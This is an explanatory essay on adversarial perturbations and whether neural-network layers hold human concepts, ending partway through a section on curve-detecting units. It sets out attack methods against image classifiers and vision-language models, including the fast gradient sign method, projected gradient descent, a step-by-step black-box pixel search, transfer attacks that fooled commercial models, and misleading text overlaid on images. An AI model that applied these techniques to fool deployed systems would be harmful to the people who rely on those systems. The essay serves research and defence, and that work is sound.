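# Small input perturbations and whether neural network representations can be understood by people

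## What does it mean to say that a network's layers hold human concepts?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers give it labelled examples, often more than a million, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the rules for telling dogs from wolves, so the finished program works but comes with no explanation of what its numbers mean. Interpretability researchers try to explain them, and many report that the layers contain familiar categories such as edges, textures, wheels and dog faces.

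In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, yet image classifiers that had labelled the originals correctly mislabelled the altered versions. One network labelled a whole series of the altered pictures "ostrich". Some researchers have taken this sensitivity as evidence that the layers do not contain the wheels and dog faces that others report finding there. Judging that inference requires defining several loose words, including "layer", "concept", "hold" and "slightly".

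### A small image classifier

One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained is small enough to describe almost completely. It takes images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images. Each image has 784 pixels, and the *input*, x, is the list of their brightnesses, each a number between 0 and 1.

The first *layer* consists of 100 *units*. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a separate weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed S-shaped function that turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, called the unit's *activation*. A second layer of 100 units does the same with the activations of the first. Each of ten output units then produces a score for one digit. A last step converts the scores into probabilities, and the digit with the highest probability is the network's answer. The network has about 89,000 weights and mislabels 1.64% of the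 test images.

The weights start out as arbitrary numbers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a *Nature* review of deep learning that the training procedure calculates, for each weight, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the error on some labelled examples. The procedure then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats both steps many times. It receives only pixels and labels, with no information about loops, strokes or corners.

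A layer's *representation* of an input is the list of all the activations the layer produces for that input. For the second layer of the digit network, this is a list of 100 numbers, which Szegedy and colleagues write as φ(x). The list can be pictured as a point in a 100-dimensional space, and two images have similar representations if their points are close together. A *direction* in this space is a weighted combination of units. Suppose three units have activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for some image, and a direction gives them the weights 1, −1 and 2 and every other unit the weight 0. The image's value along this direction is 0.9 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.7. A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 for that unit and 0 for every other.

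Networks for photographs work in the same way on a larger scale. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its input is a colour picture 224 pixels square, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 sets of weights, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and applies each set at regular steps across the picture. Each set produces a map of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the set's pattern occurs. In these networks, though, "unit" usually means a whole channel. Four more layers of this kind follow. The last has 256 channels and represents a picture as a list of 9,216 numbers.

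### The common picture of the layers

LeCun and colleagues summarise what many researchers believe a network's layers do. The first layer typically detects edges at particular orientations and places. The next detects small arrangements of edges, a later one combines these into parts of familiar objects, and the layers after that detect objects as combinations of parts.

Zeiler and Fergus looked for this order in their own network, which they trained on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a random subset of channels in each of layers 2 to 5, found each channel's nine strongest activations over a set of held-out photographs, and traced each activation back to the pixels that caused it. In layer 2 they saw corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 had channels for printed text and for textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and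 birds' legs, and layer 5 for whole keyboards and whole dogs. The nine photographs for one layer 5 channel seemed to have nothing in common, but the traced pixels showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. Even when a channel's nine strongest activations are alike, they give no information about its many weaker ones.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make the most ambitious version of the claim that layers hold human concepts. They hold that networks consist of understandable features, from curve detectors in early layers to detectors for wheels and floppy ears in later ones, and that researchers can study these features rigorously. They report that many researchers take it almost for granted that units are meaningful, while others think networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns too faint for people to see. Part of the difficulty, they write,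 is that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object.

Good performance alone cannot establish that a network uses human concepts. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) reconstructs the reasoning behind the idea that it does: networks now perform tasks that only people could once perform, and people use concepts to perform them, so networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them somewhere. The weak step is from the same task to the same concepts. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by overall shape, by pleats and laces, by a fine texture in the wool that no shopper notices, or by a background colour that happened to be common in the sweater photographs. Any of these would produce correct labels on similar photographs. In *Dear XAI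 Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) add that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate with one another, and that training a classifier does not impose this need.

### When a part of a network represents a concept

Freiesleben calls a concept a *human concept* if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. In computer vision, the usual candidates are colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, which *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) lists as understandable terms.

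Freiesleben's definition is broad enough to let the set of human concepts grow. Olah and colleagues describe channels that respond to a blurred pattern on one side and fine detail on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. They had not expected this category before they examined the network, but they then named it and explained it to others, so it now counts as a human concept under Freiesleben's test. A network can therefore hold something that people can understand even though they had no word for it when training ended.

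Freiesleben's account of representation has two conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if

- the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and
- removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction (functional role).

The part of a network that represents a concept can be a unit, a group of units or a quantity computed from them. In Freiesleben's example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing the part makes the network fail at sums it could do before.

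Coactivation alone would be too easy to satisfy. Freiesleben and König imagine a bird classifier with a unit that is active for wings, but removing the unit barely changes the answers for birds with different wings, so the classifier does not rely on it to recognise wings. Zeiler and Fergus found a mild case of this mismatch when they covered parts of a photograph of a car with a grey square. The most active channel in layer 5 responded to the lettering on the car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. Functional role would also be too easy to satisfy on its own. If a unit carried the overall brightness of the picture, removing it might ruin the recognition of birds even though the unit had nothing to do with wings. Both conditions also come in degrees, and Freiesleben expects a perfect fit to be the exception.

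Disciplines differ on what counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) sorts how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about neural representation into three levels. At the lowest level, a representation carries information. At the next, the information is in a format that later stages could use, and at the highest, later stages do use it. Coactivation is evidence for the lowest level, while functional role belongs to the highest. Two researchers who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree on whether a layer "represents" wheels if they have different levels in mind.

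### Three claims and two tools

The claim that a network's layers hold human concepts can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The most modest version, the use claim, is that the network uses human concepts. For example, something in its computation, in whatever form, correlates with the presence of wheels and affects the answer. The unit claim is more specific. It says that single units hold the concepts, so a researcher could write a name beside each unit in a layer. The direction claim is that concepts correspond to directions, where a direction may be a single unit or a combination of several. Olah and colleagues take this last view, using the word *feature* for a property that a network represents. They find that looking at single units is often enough, but that a combination of units is sometimes a better guide.

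If the unit claim is true, so is the direction claim, because every unit is a direction, but the converse does not hold. The use claim could be true while the other two are false, if a network distinguished wheels by some pattern across a layer that no weighted sum picks out. There are also practical reasons to distinguish the claims. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No single name fits that unit, but a suitable combination of it with other units might still separate the cats from the cars. Freiesleben and König point to dropout, a common training technique that discourages a network from relying heavily on any one unit and so favours concepts spread over many. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and finds little support for the idea that single units hold them.

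Researchers often look for a concept's direction by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a layer's activations. They collect images that show the concept, say stripes, and images that do not, record the layer's activations for each, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The fitted weights define a direction for "striped". Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, judge such a probe by how many new images of the concept it recovers, and by how much that figure varies with the choice of comparison images. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable format, but not that the network uses it. The example images may also fail to isolate the intended concept. Freiesleben observes that if the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction for "basketball" could be one for "orange".

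A probe can find only the concepts that someone has thought to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* learns features without being given a list of concepts. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton's *Deep Learning for AI* describes an ordinary autoencoder as learning a layer of feature detectors whose activities can be used to reconstruct its input. The sparse version takes another network's activations as its input and represents them with a few active features from a large learned set. People then inspect which of the original network's inputs activate each feature and try to name it.

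### Perturbations and adversarial examples

A *perturbation* is a small change to an input. For an image it is a list of numbers, δ, one for each pixel, and the perturbed image is x + δ. "Small" has no meaning until somebody chooses a measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that change.
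- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any one pixel.

An image could have three pixels with brightnesses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Perturbation A changes them to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and perturbation B to 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0.

| Perturbation | Change to each pixel | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
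| A | 0, +0.3, −0.4 | 2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 3 | √0.03 ≈ 0.17 | 0.1 |

Perturbation A is the smaller one under L0 but the larger one under L2 and L∞. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes that L0 is not strictly a norm, the mathematical term for a measure of length. Doubling every change should double the length, but L0 stays the same because it counts only how many pixels changed.

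Published perturbation sizes depend on the brightness scale. Carlini and Wagner use a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel going from black to white changes by 1, whereas on a scale from 0 to 255 it would change by 255. L2 also depends heavily on the size of the image. If each of the 150,528 numbers in the photograph described above changes by 0.01, L∞ is 0.01 but L2 is about 3.9. Szegedy and colleagues avoid this by dividing the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the square root, which gives 0.01 again.

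An experimenter normally fixes a *perturbation budget*, ε (epsilon), the largest perturbation allowed under the chosen norm. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, every pixel may change, but none by more than 0.01. The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "too small for a person to care about". Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left makes no difference to a viewer but can be a large change under all three measures. Turning one pixel white in a black sky has an L0 of only 1 but is easy to see. Carlini and Wagner state that no distance measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, who use L∞ budgets in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also call for measures closer to perception.

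An *adversarial example* is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make the network answer wrongly, although the true label has not changed. Attackers usually find the perturbation with a search that uses the network's own weights. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. The true label is the one people would give. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial images as ones that humans still recognise as members of the original class. If the perturbation made a 3 look like an 8 to people, "8" would be the correct answer and the input would not be an adversarial example.

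In *adversarial training*, engineers repeatedly construct perturbed inputs that fool the current network and train it on them with their true labels. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as minimizing a maximum. For each image x with label y, the maximum is the largest value of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), a measure of the network's error, over all allowed perturbations δ. Training seeks the weights θ that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. The result is called a *robust model*, as opposed to a *standard model*. NIST notes that the gain in resistance usually reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs somewhat.

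### The argument from small perturbations

Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows, so they expected a network that recognises objects well to withstand such perturbations. Networks turned out not to, and Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that current models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner".

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, carried the thought into the layers. They made 500,000 adversarial images and compared the activations these produced with the activations for real photographs. The adversarial images looked like their originals, but their representations were largely inconsistent with those of the originals. Dong and colleagues concluded that units do not truly detect objects or parts, and that whole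 representations are not robust codes for visual concepts. The word "robust" leaves room for a layer that codes a concept in a fragile way. Without it, the argument is simpler and its conclusion stronger:

1. A layer that holds human concepts responds alike to inputs to which the same concepts apply.
2. A tiny perturbation does not change which concepts apply to an input.
3. Tiny perturbations change the layer's response greatly.
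4. So the layer does not hold human concepts.

Read strictly, Freiesleben's coactivation condition requires a layer to respond alike to all inputs to which the same concepts apply, including inputs built to deceive the network. By definition, the tiny perturbation in an adversarial example leaves the correct label unchanged, and the argument extends this from the label "bird" to concepts such as wings, beaks and feathers. How much a layer's response changes must be measured, and saying that it changes "greatly" requires a standard of comparison. Dong and colleagues use the typical distance between the representations of ordinary photographs. The same argument can be made about units or directions instead of layers, and its conclusion then counts against the corresponding claim.

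## How small a change to the input is enough to change the output?

Changing a photograph by less than two of the 255 brightness steps per pixel can be enough, if someone chooses the changes to suit the network. Szegedy and colleagues reached such small perturbations by turning the search for an adversarial example into a minimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 length that meets two conditions:

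- the network gives x + δ the label l, and
- every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.

Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised a sum of two terms, c|δ| + L(x + δ, l). The first term grows with the size of the perturbation. The second is the network's loss when l is treated as the correct label, and it shrinks as the network gets closer to answering l. The constant c sets the balance between the two. The procedure lowers the sum step by step using the *gradient* of the loss, which lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It repeats the search with other values of c until it finds a small perturbation that produces the label l. The size of this perturbation is only an upper limit on the smallest change needed, since the search may have missed a smaller one.

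Perturbations averaging 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1 made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label 64 photographs "ostrich". The MNIST digits allow a comparison with random noise. The table shows results for the digit network with two layers of 100 units, on its training images. Sizes are L2 distances averaged over the pixels, as in the previous section.

| Change to the digits | Size | Error rate |
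|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% |
| Perturbations chosen for this network | 0.058 | 100% |

Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. Chosen perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. An explanation of why such small chosen perturbations cause errors also has to account for the networks' tolerance of much larger random noise.

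The perturbations also *transfer*, meaning that one made for one network sometimes fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half, trained networks on each half, and perturbed the test images to fool one of these networks. The perturbed images produced an error rate of 26.2% in a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network of the original design trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size produced about 2.5%, hardly more than no noise. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still produced less than 3%. The smallest successful perturbations are therefore fairly specific to one network, but slightly larger ones transfer much more often.

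### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation based on the weighted sum that every unit computes.

Suppose a classifier's score for a label is w · x, the sum of each pixel's brightness times its weight. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n pixels and weights whose average size is m, the score rises by εmn.

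Take a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs, weights that all have size 0.01, and a change of 1/255 to each input, the smallest step that an ordinary image file records. Each input contributes only about 0.00004. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights, the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

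√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The chosen perturbation moves the score 388 times as far as the random one, although both change every input by the same amount. For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, the ratio would be 28.

Whether 5.9 is a large shift depends on how large the scores normally are. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the picture, an unperturbed picture would typically score within about √150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 3.9 of zero, because no input exceeds 1. A shift of 5.9 would turn a typical positive score negative. Training does relate the weights to the pictures, so real scores can be larger, but a perturbation whose signs are chosen using the weights still shifts the score more than one with random signs.

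A deep network is not a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argue, however, that engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. One common type of unit, for example, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the network is close to linear around an image, one calculation of the gradient should be enough to fool it. This is the *fast gradient sign method*:

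δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss for the true label y, and "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method needs one backward pass through the network, whereas the earlier search needed many.

The method worked on several kinds of model. With a budget (ε) of 0.007, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave to an ImageNet picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures 32 pixels square in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 (after rescaling of the pixel values) produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 produced an error rate of 89.4%. That budget is a quarter of the brightness range, which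 is not tiny, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read the altered ones without difficulty.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a classifier with no hidden layers, just one weighted sum of the pixels, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the same limit on perturbation size. The most damaging perturbation was the pattern of signs of its weights, which people would not recognise as related to 3s and 7s. This is a problem for the argument from small perturbations, because the classifier has no hidden layer in which human concepts could be present or missing, yet it is at least as easy to fool as the deep ones. The sensitivity can therefore arise without any fault in what hidden layers represent.

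The paper itself is more pessimistic. It compares modern classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail on unusual inputs, and it concludes that they "are not learning the true underlying concepts". But it also calls the criticism of deep networks in particular somewhat misguided, because a deep network can in principle keep its output constant around each training image while still giving different images different labels, which a single weighted sum cannot do. Ordinary training does nothing to make deep networks behave this way.

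If adversarial examples lay in tiny, scattered pockets, moving a little further in the same direction should usually restore the right answer. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for a digit, the scores instead changed along nearly straight lines, as the linear account predicts, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that raises one network's loss often raises another's. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only near particular points. When both the deep network and the other model were wrong, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the radial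 basis function network 54.3%. They acknowledge that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) supports part of the account with a proof about networks with random weights, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer below. Montanari and Wu proved that as the number of inputs grows, a step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1, even though the step becomes negligible compared with the input. The proof puts no upper limit on the number of units per layer. It requires the network to be close to linear only along the gradient, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that it had to be close to linear in every direction around the image.

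A network with random weights has not learned anything, so its sensitivity cannot come from having learned the wrong concepts. The proof does not cover trained networks, and training could in principle remove this sensitivity or add new causes. Montanari and Wu also discuss geometric theories, which show that nearly every point in a high-dimensional space can lie close to a boundary between labels. These theories explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why one step along the gradient finds them. Other researchers attribute the sensitivity to superposition or to predictive patterns in the data that people do not use. Montanari and Wu note that the explanation based on data patterns is compatible with approximate linearity.

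### Changing a few pixels without access to the weights

Both methods above need the network's weights and can change every pixel. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) changed only a few pixels, and did so without the network's weights, gradients or training data. Their attacker can only submit images and observe the output. Researchers call this a *black-box* attack, as opposed to a *white-box* attack, in which the attacker can inspect the network.

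Their study begins with single pixels. A pixel is *critical* if changing it alone makes the network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Pixel values in their networks range from a negative lower limit to a positive upper limit. To test a pixel, they replace each of its colour values with a fixed number p, keeping the original sign. With p = 1, a pixel with values 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 becomes 1, −1 and 1. With p = 100, it becomes 100, −100 and 100.

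For each of 1,000 test images, they changed randomly drawn pixels one at a time and recorded how many were critical. They made half as many draws as the image had pixels. On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels tried were critical. Some images changed label even with p = 1. Altering one pixel changed the label from "automobile" to "truck" for one image and from "cat" to "dog" for another. Critical pixels were less common in MNIST, where most pixels are background, and in STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels square, so each pixel has less influence. For ImageNet photographs, they altered random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, and tried up to 5,000 sets per image. Larger values of p again made it easier to find a set that changed the label.

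The 80% figure is less remarkable than it sounds because it relies on a pixel value of 100, which is so far outside the valid range that no real image could contain it. A weighted sum does not limit such a value, so a single pixel can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones. The change is small only in the number of pixels altered, which is the L0 measure. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan recognised the problem and designed another attack that always ends with a valid image.

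That attack is a *greedy local search*. It goes through the following steps:

1. Choose 10% of the pixel positions at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, make a trial copy of the current image with only that pixel changed, and obtain the probability that the network gives to the true label.
3. Select the five pixels whose changes reduce this probability the most.
4. Alter those five pixels in the current image by multiplying their colour values by 1.5. If a value leaves the valid range, wrap it round to the other end.
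5. Stop if the network's answer is now wrong. Otherwise, take the pixels in small squares around the five as the new candidates and return to step 2, for at most 150 rounds.

The search is greedy because each round uses the changes that look best at that moment, and local because each new round searches near the last successful pixels. It needs somewhat more information than the random test, which uses only the label. The wrapping in step 4 keeps the image valid but can change a pixel drastically. For example, if the range is −1 to 1 and the perturbation raises a pixel from 0.8 to 1.2, subtracting the full width of 2 gives −0.8, which turns a bright pixel dark. The perturbations therefore affect few pixels, but the change to each pixel can be large.

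The table gives results for several networks. The last column, calculated from the two error rates, is the share of originally correct answers that the attack made incorrect.

| Images and network | Error before | Error after | Pixels changed | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% | 97% |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 0.33% | 91.42% | 2.24% | 91% |
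| STL-10, Network-in-Network | 29.81% | 58.17% | 1.20% | 40% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 0.43% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 19-layer VGG | 46.40% | 72.07% | 0.55% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, 3.75% of the pixels is about 38 out of 1,024. On ImageNet, 0.43% is a little over 200 out of 50,176. The 93.59% error rate on ImageNet overstates the effect of the changes, because the network already mislabelled more than half of the pictures before any change. The 19-layer network kept about half of its correct answers. The wrong answers on ImageNet had an average probability of about 0.3, making them much less confident than the mistakes that Goodfellow and colleagues reported.

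Even so, the local search often did better than the fast gradient sign method, which has full access to the network. With ε = 0.2, that method raised the error of the same CIFAR-10 network only to 70.69%. The local search could also push the true label out of the network's top four choices for 60% of the CIFAR-10 images. Between 25% and 43% of its adversarial images also fooled modified versions of the network with different filter sizes, numbers of layers or training settings, so a perturbation does not have to cover the whole image to transfer.

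Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the chosen pixels with *saliency maps*, which rank the pixels of an image by how strongly a tiny change to each would affect the probability of the true label. Researchers use these maps to show which parts of a picture influenced an answer. Calculating one requires the gradient, which the attack has no access to. On average, the most salient 10% of pixels contained over 23% of the pixels the search chose, compared with 10% expected from random choice. With around 200 chosen pixels per image, this is very unlikely to be due to chance. By testing pixels one at a time, the search recovers part of the information in the gradient.

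A saliency map only partly identifies the pixels that can change the output, since up to 77% of the pixels chosen by the search lie outside the most salient tenth. One likely reason is that the map describes tiny changes to the original image, whereas the search makes large changes and continues from the altered image.

The networks in this study are old. Network-in-Network and the VGG family date from 2013 and 2014. The study also measured only outputs, so it shows that changing a few dozen pixels can change a label, but not whether this disturbed the early layers, the later ones or just the final choice between two close scores. It therefore doesn't test the argument's third premise, that tiny perturbations greatly change a layer's response.

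### Stronger attacks and the best defences

The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. The fast gradient sign method uses it to take one full-sized step, which can go wrong if the loss curves along the way. *Projected gradient descent* takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the rule for an L∞ budget, under the name of a close relative, the basic iterative method:

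xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The clip function is the "projection": it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The word "descent" in "projected gradient descent" is misleading, because the attack increases the loss. That study's white-box experiments used 20 steps of size 0.15ε. If ε is 8/255, each step is 1.2/255. Seven steps in the same direction would put a pixel 8.4/255 from its original value, so the clip function reduces that distance to 8/255.

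Mądry and colleagues based adversarial training on this method, using it to approximate the maximum in their formula, the worst perturbation within the budget. The method is a search, so its failure does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Many defences have looked strong only because researchers tested them with weak attacks. Researchers set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to distinguish these defences from robust ones. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks, and also records lower results when someone finds a better attack. Four published defences on its CIFAR-10 list are less than 2% accurate under attack.

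The leaderboard's main measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench. The others come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's 186 robust models with standard ones. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test and model | L∞ budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
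|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard model | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, model of Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best model | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, best model | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

A budget of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, is enough to change every correct answer of a standard CIFAR-10 model. At the same budget, the best robust CIFAR-10 model, whose training included 300 million synthetic images, loses about one correct answer in five. The best robust ImageNet model loses about the same share at half that budget. The results for these two robust models may be slightly too favourable because they rest on AutoAttack alone. Both models use MeanSparse, and a more specialised attack reduced the robust accuracy of a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%.

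These figures have hardly changed for two years. Bunzel reports that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Robust models also still lose accuracy on unperturbed pictures. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than standard models of the same design.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture together with a question or instruction and reply in text. They are far more capable than the classifiers above, but attackers can still fool them. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a perturbed picture of a panda that a GPT-5 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog when it was uploaded through their ordinary web pages. All three also described a perturbed picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The attackers had no access to the models' weights and relied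 on transfer. These pictures are illustrative examples, so they show that such failures occur in recent commercial models but not how often.

Sensitivity varies widely among small open models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the attacker tried to make a model describe one randomly chosen picture as another, unrelated one. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, Granite-Vision changed its description of a picture from a military tank to an ambulance. At larger budgets, the attack succeeded on this model more than 45% of the time. On Phi-3.5-Vision, it succeeded about 2% of the time at every budget. This does not show that Phi-3.5-Vision is robust in general, because forcing one particular wrong answer is much harder than causing any mistake.

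Vision-language models also change their answers when nobody has searched for a perturbation that would fool them. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels that left one side around to the other. On 560 pictures, about 8% of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer, and 19% of the pictures had at least one shift that did so. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctly agreed that a picture contained two monarch butterflies, then answered "no" after a shift of two pixels.

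Newer and larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to small changes. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA families and found that larger models gave more correct answers but were at least as sensitive to small changes as smaller ones. For the smallest Qwen3-VL model, at least one mild change altered the answer for 37.6% of pictures. This total includes text written across the picture, such as "Answer is B", which is closer to a misleading instruction than to a small visual change. Sideways shifts alone changed the answer for 16.8%.

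Some of these changes probably reflect guessing. The shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, as we would expect if the model had no firm basis for either answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to be correct on questions where its answers were stable. But guessing does not explain everything. In the butterfly example, the probability of "yes" swung widely from one shift to the next instead of staying near 50%.

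Even a slight shift of the picture can be a large perturbation under L2 or L∞, so these experiments use a different standard of smallness from the leaderboards. Their standard is closer to the one that matters for the argument from small perturbations, because its second premise requires only that the same concepts still apply to the picture.

### What counts as a small change to text

A small change is harder to define for text than for images, because a word can't be altered slightly the way a pixel can be brightened by 1/255. Counting the changed words is roughly equivalent to L0, but it poorly measures how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a question changes one word and can reverse the correct answer, while translating the question into French changes nearly every word without changing the correct answer.

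Rosenfeld and colleagues instead count a change to text as small if it preserves the meaning. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, rephrase each question and translate it into 11 languages, and then checked whether the vision-language model's answer stayed the same. When "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" became "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?", Qwen2.5-VL-7B again switched from "yes" to "no". On the full set of questions, this model's answer stayed the same under every rephrasing for more than 60% of the samples. For about half of the samples, it stayed the same under both the rephrasings and the changes to the picture.

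This definition changes the role of the argument's second premise. An experimenter can measure a perturbation to an image first and then ask whether it leaves the concepts unchanged, but a perturbation to text counts as small only because somebody has already judged that the meaning is the same. If a rephrased question differs subtly in meaning from the original, a changed answer may be correct.

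## Do single neurons stand for human concepts on ordinary images?

A perturbation can disturb a concept inside a network only if the network represents that concept, so the evidence from ordinary images comes first. Most of this evidence concerns the unit claim, that single units (or neurons) represent human concepts. Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation and functional role, are one way to judge this claim.

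### Pictures made to excite a unit

Zeiler and Fergus looked for existing photographs that strongly activated a channel. *Activation maximisation* creates a new picture instead. The search usually starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the activation of one chosen unit, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed. An adversarial attack uses a very similar search but starts from a photograph and keeps the change small. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* explains that researchers usually constrain the picture to reduce noise, for example by limiting the differences between neighbouring pixels.

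The result is called a *feature visualisation*. In Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the visualisations for GoogLeNet show edges in early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects in later layers.

Olah and colleagues do not rely on such pictures alone. Their most detailed case concerns units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle, for which they give several kinds of evidence:

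- Feature visualisations, strongly activating photographs and artificial test images all show curves.
- When a curve rotates, the unit for its old angle stops responding and the unit for the next angle starts.
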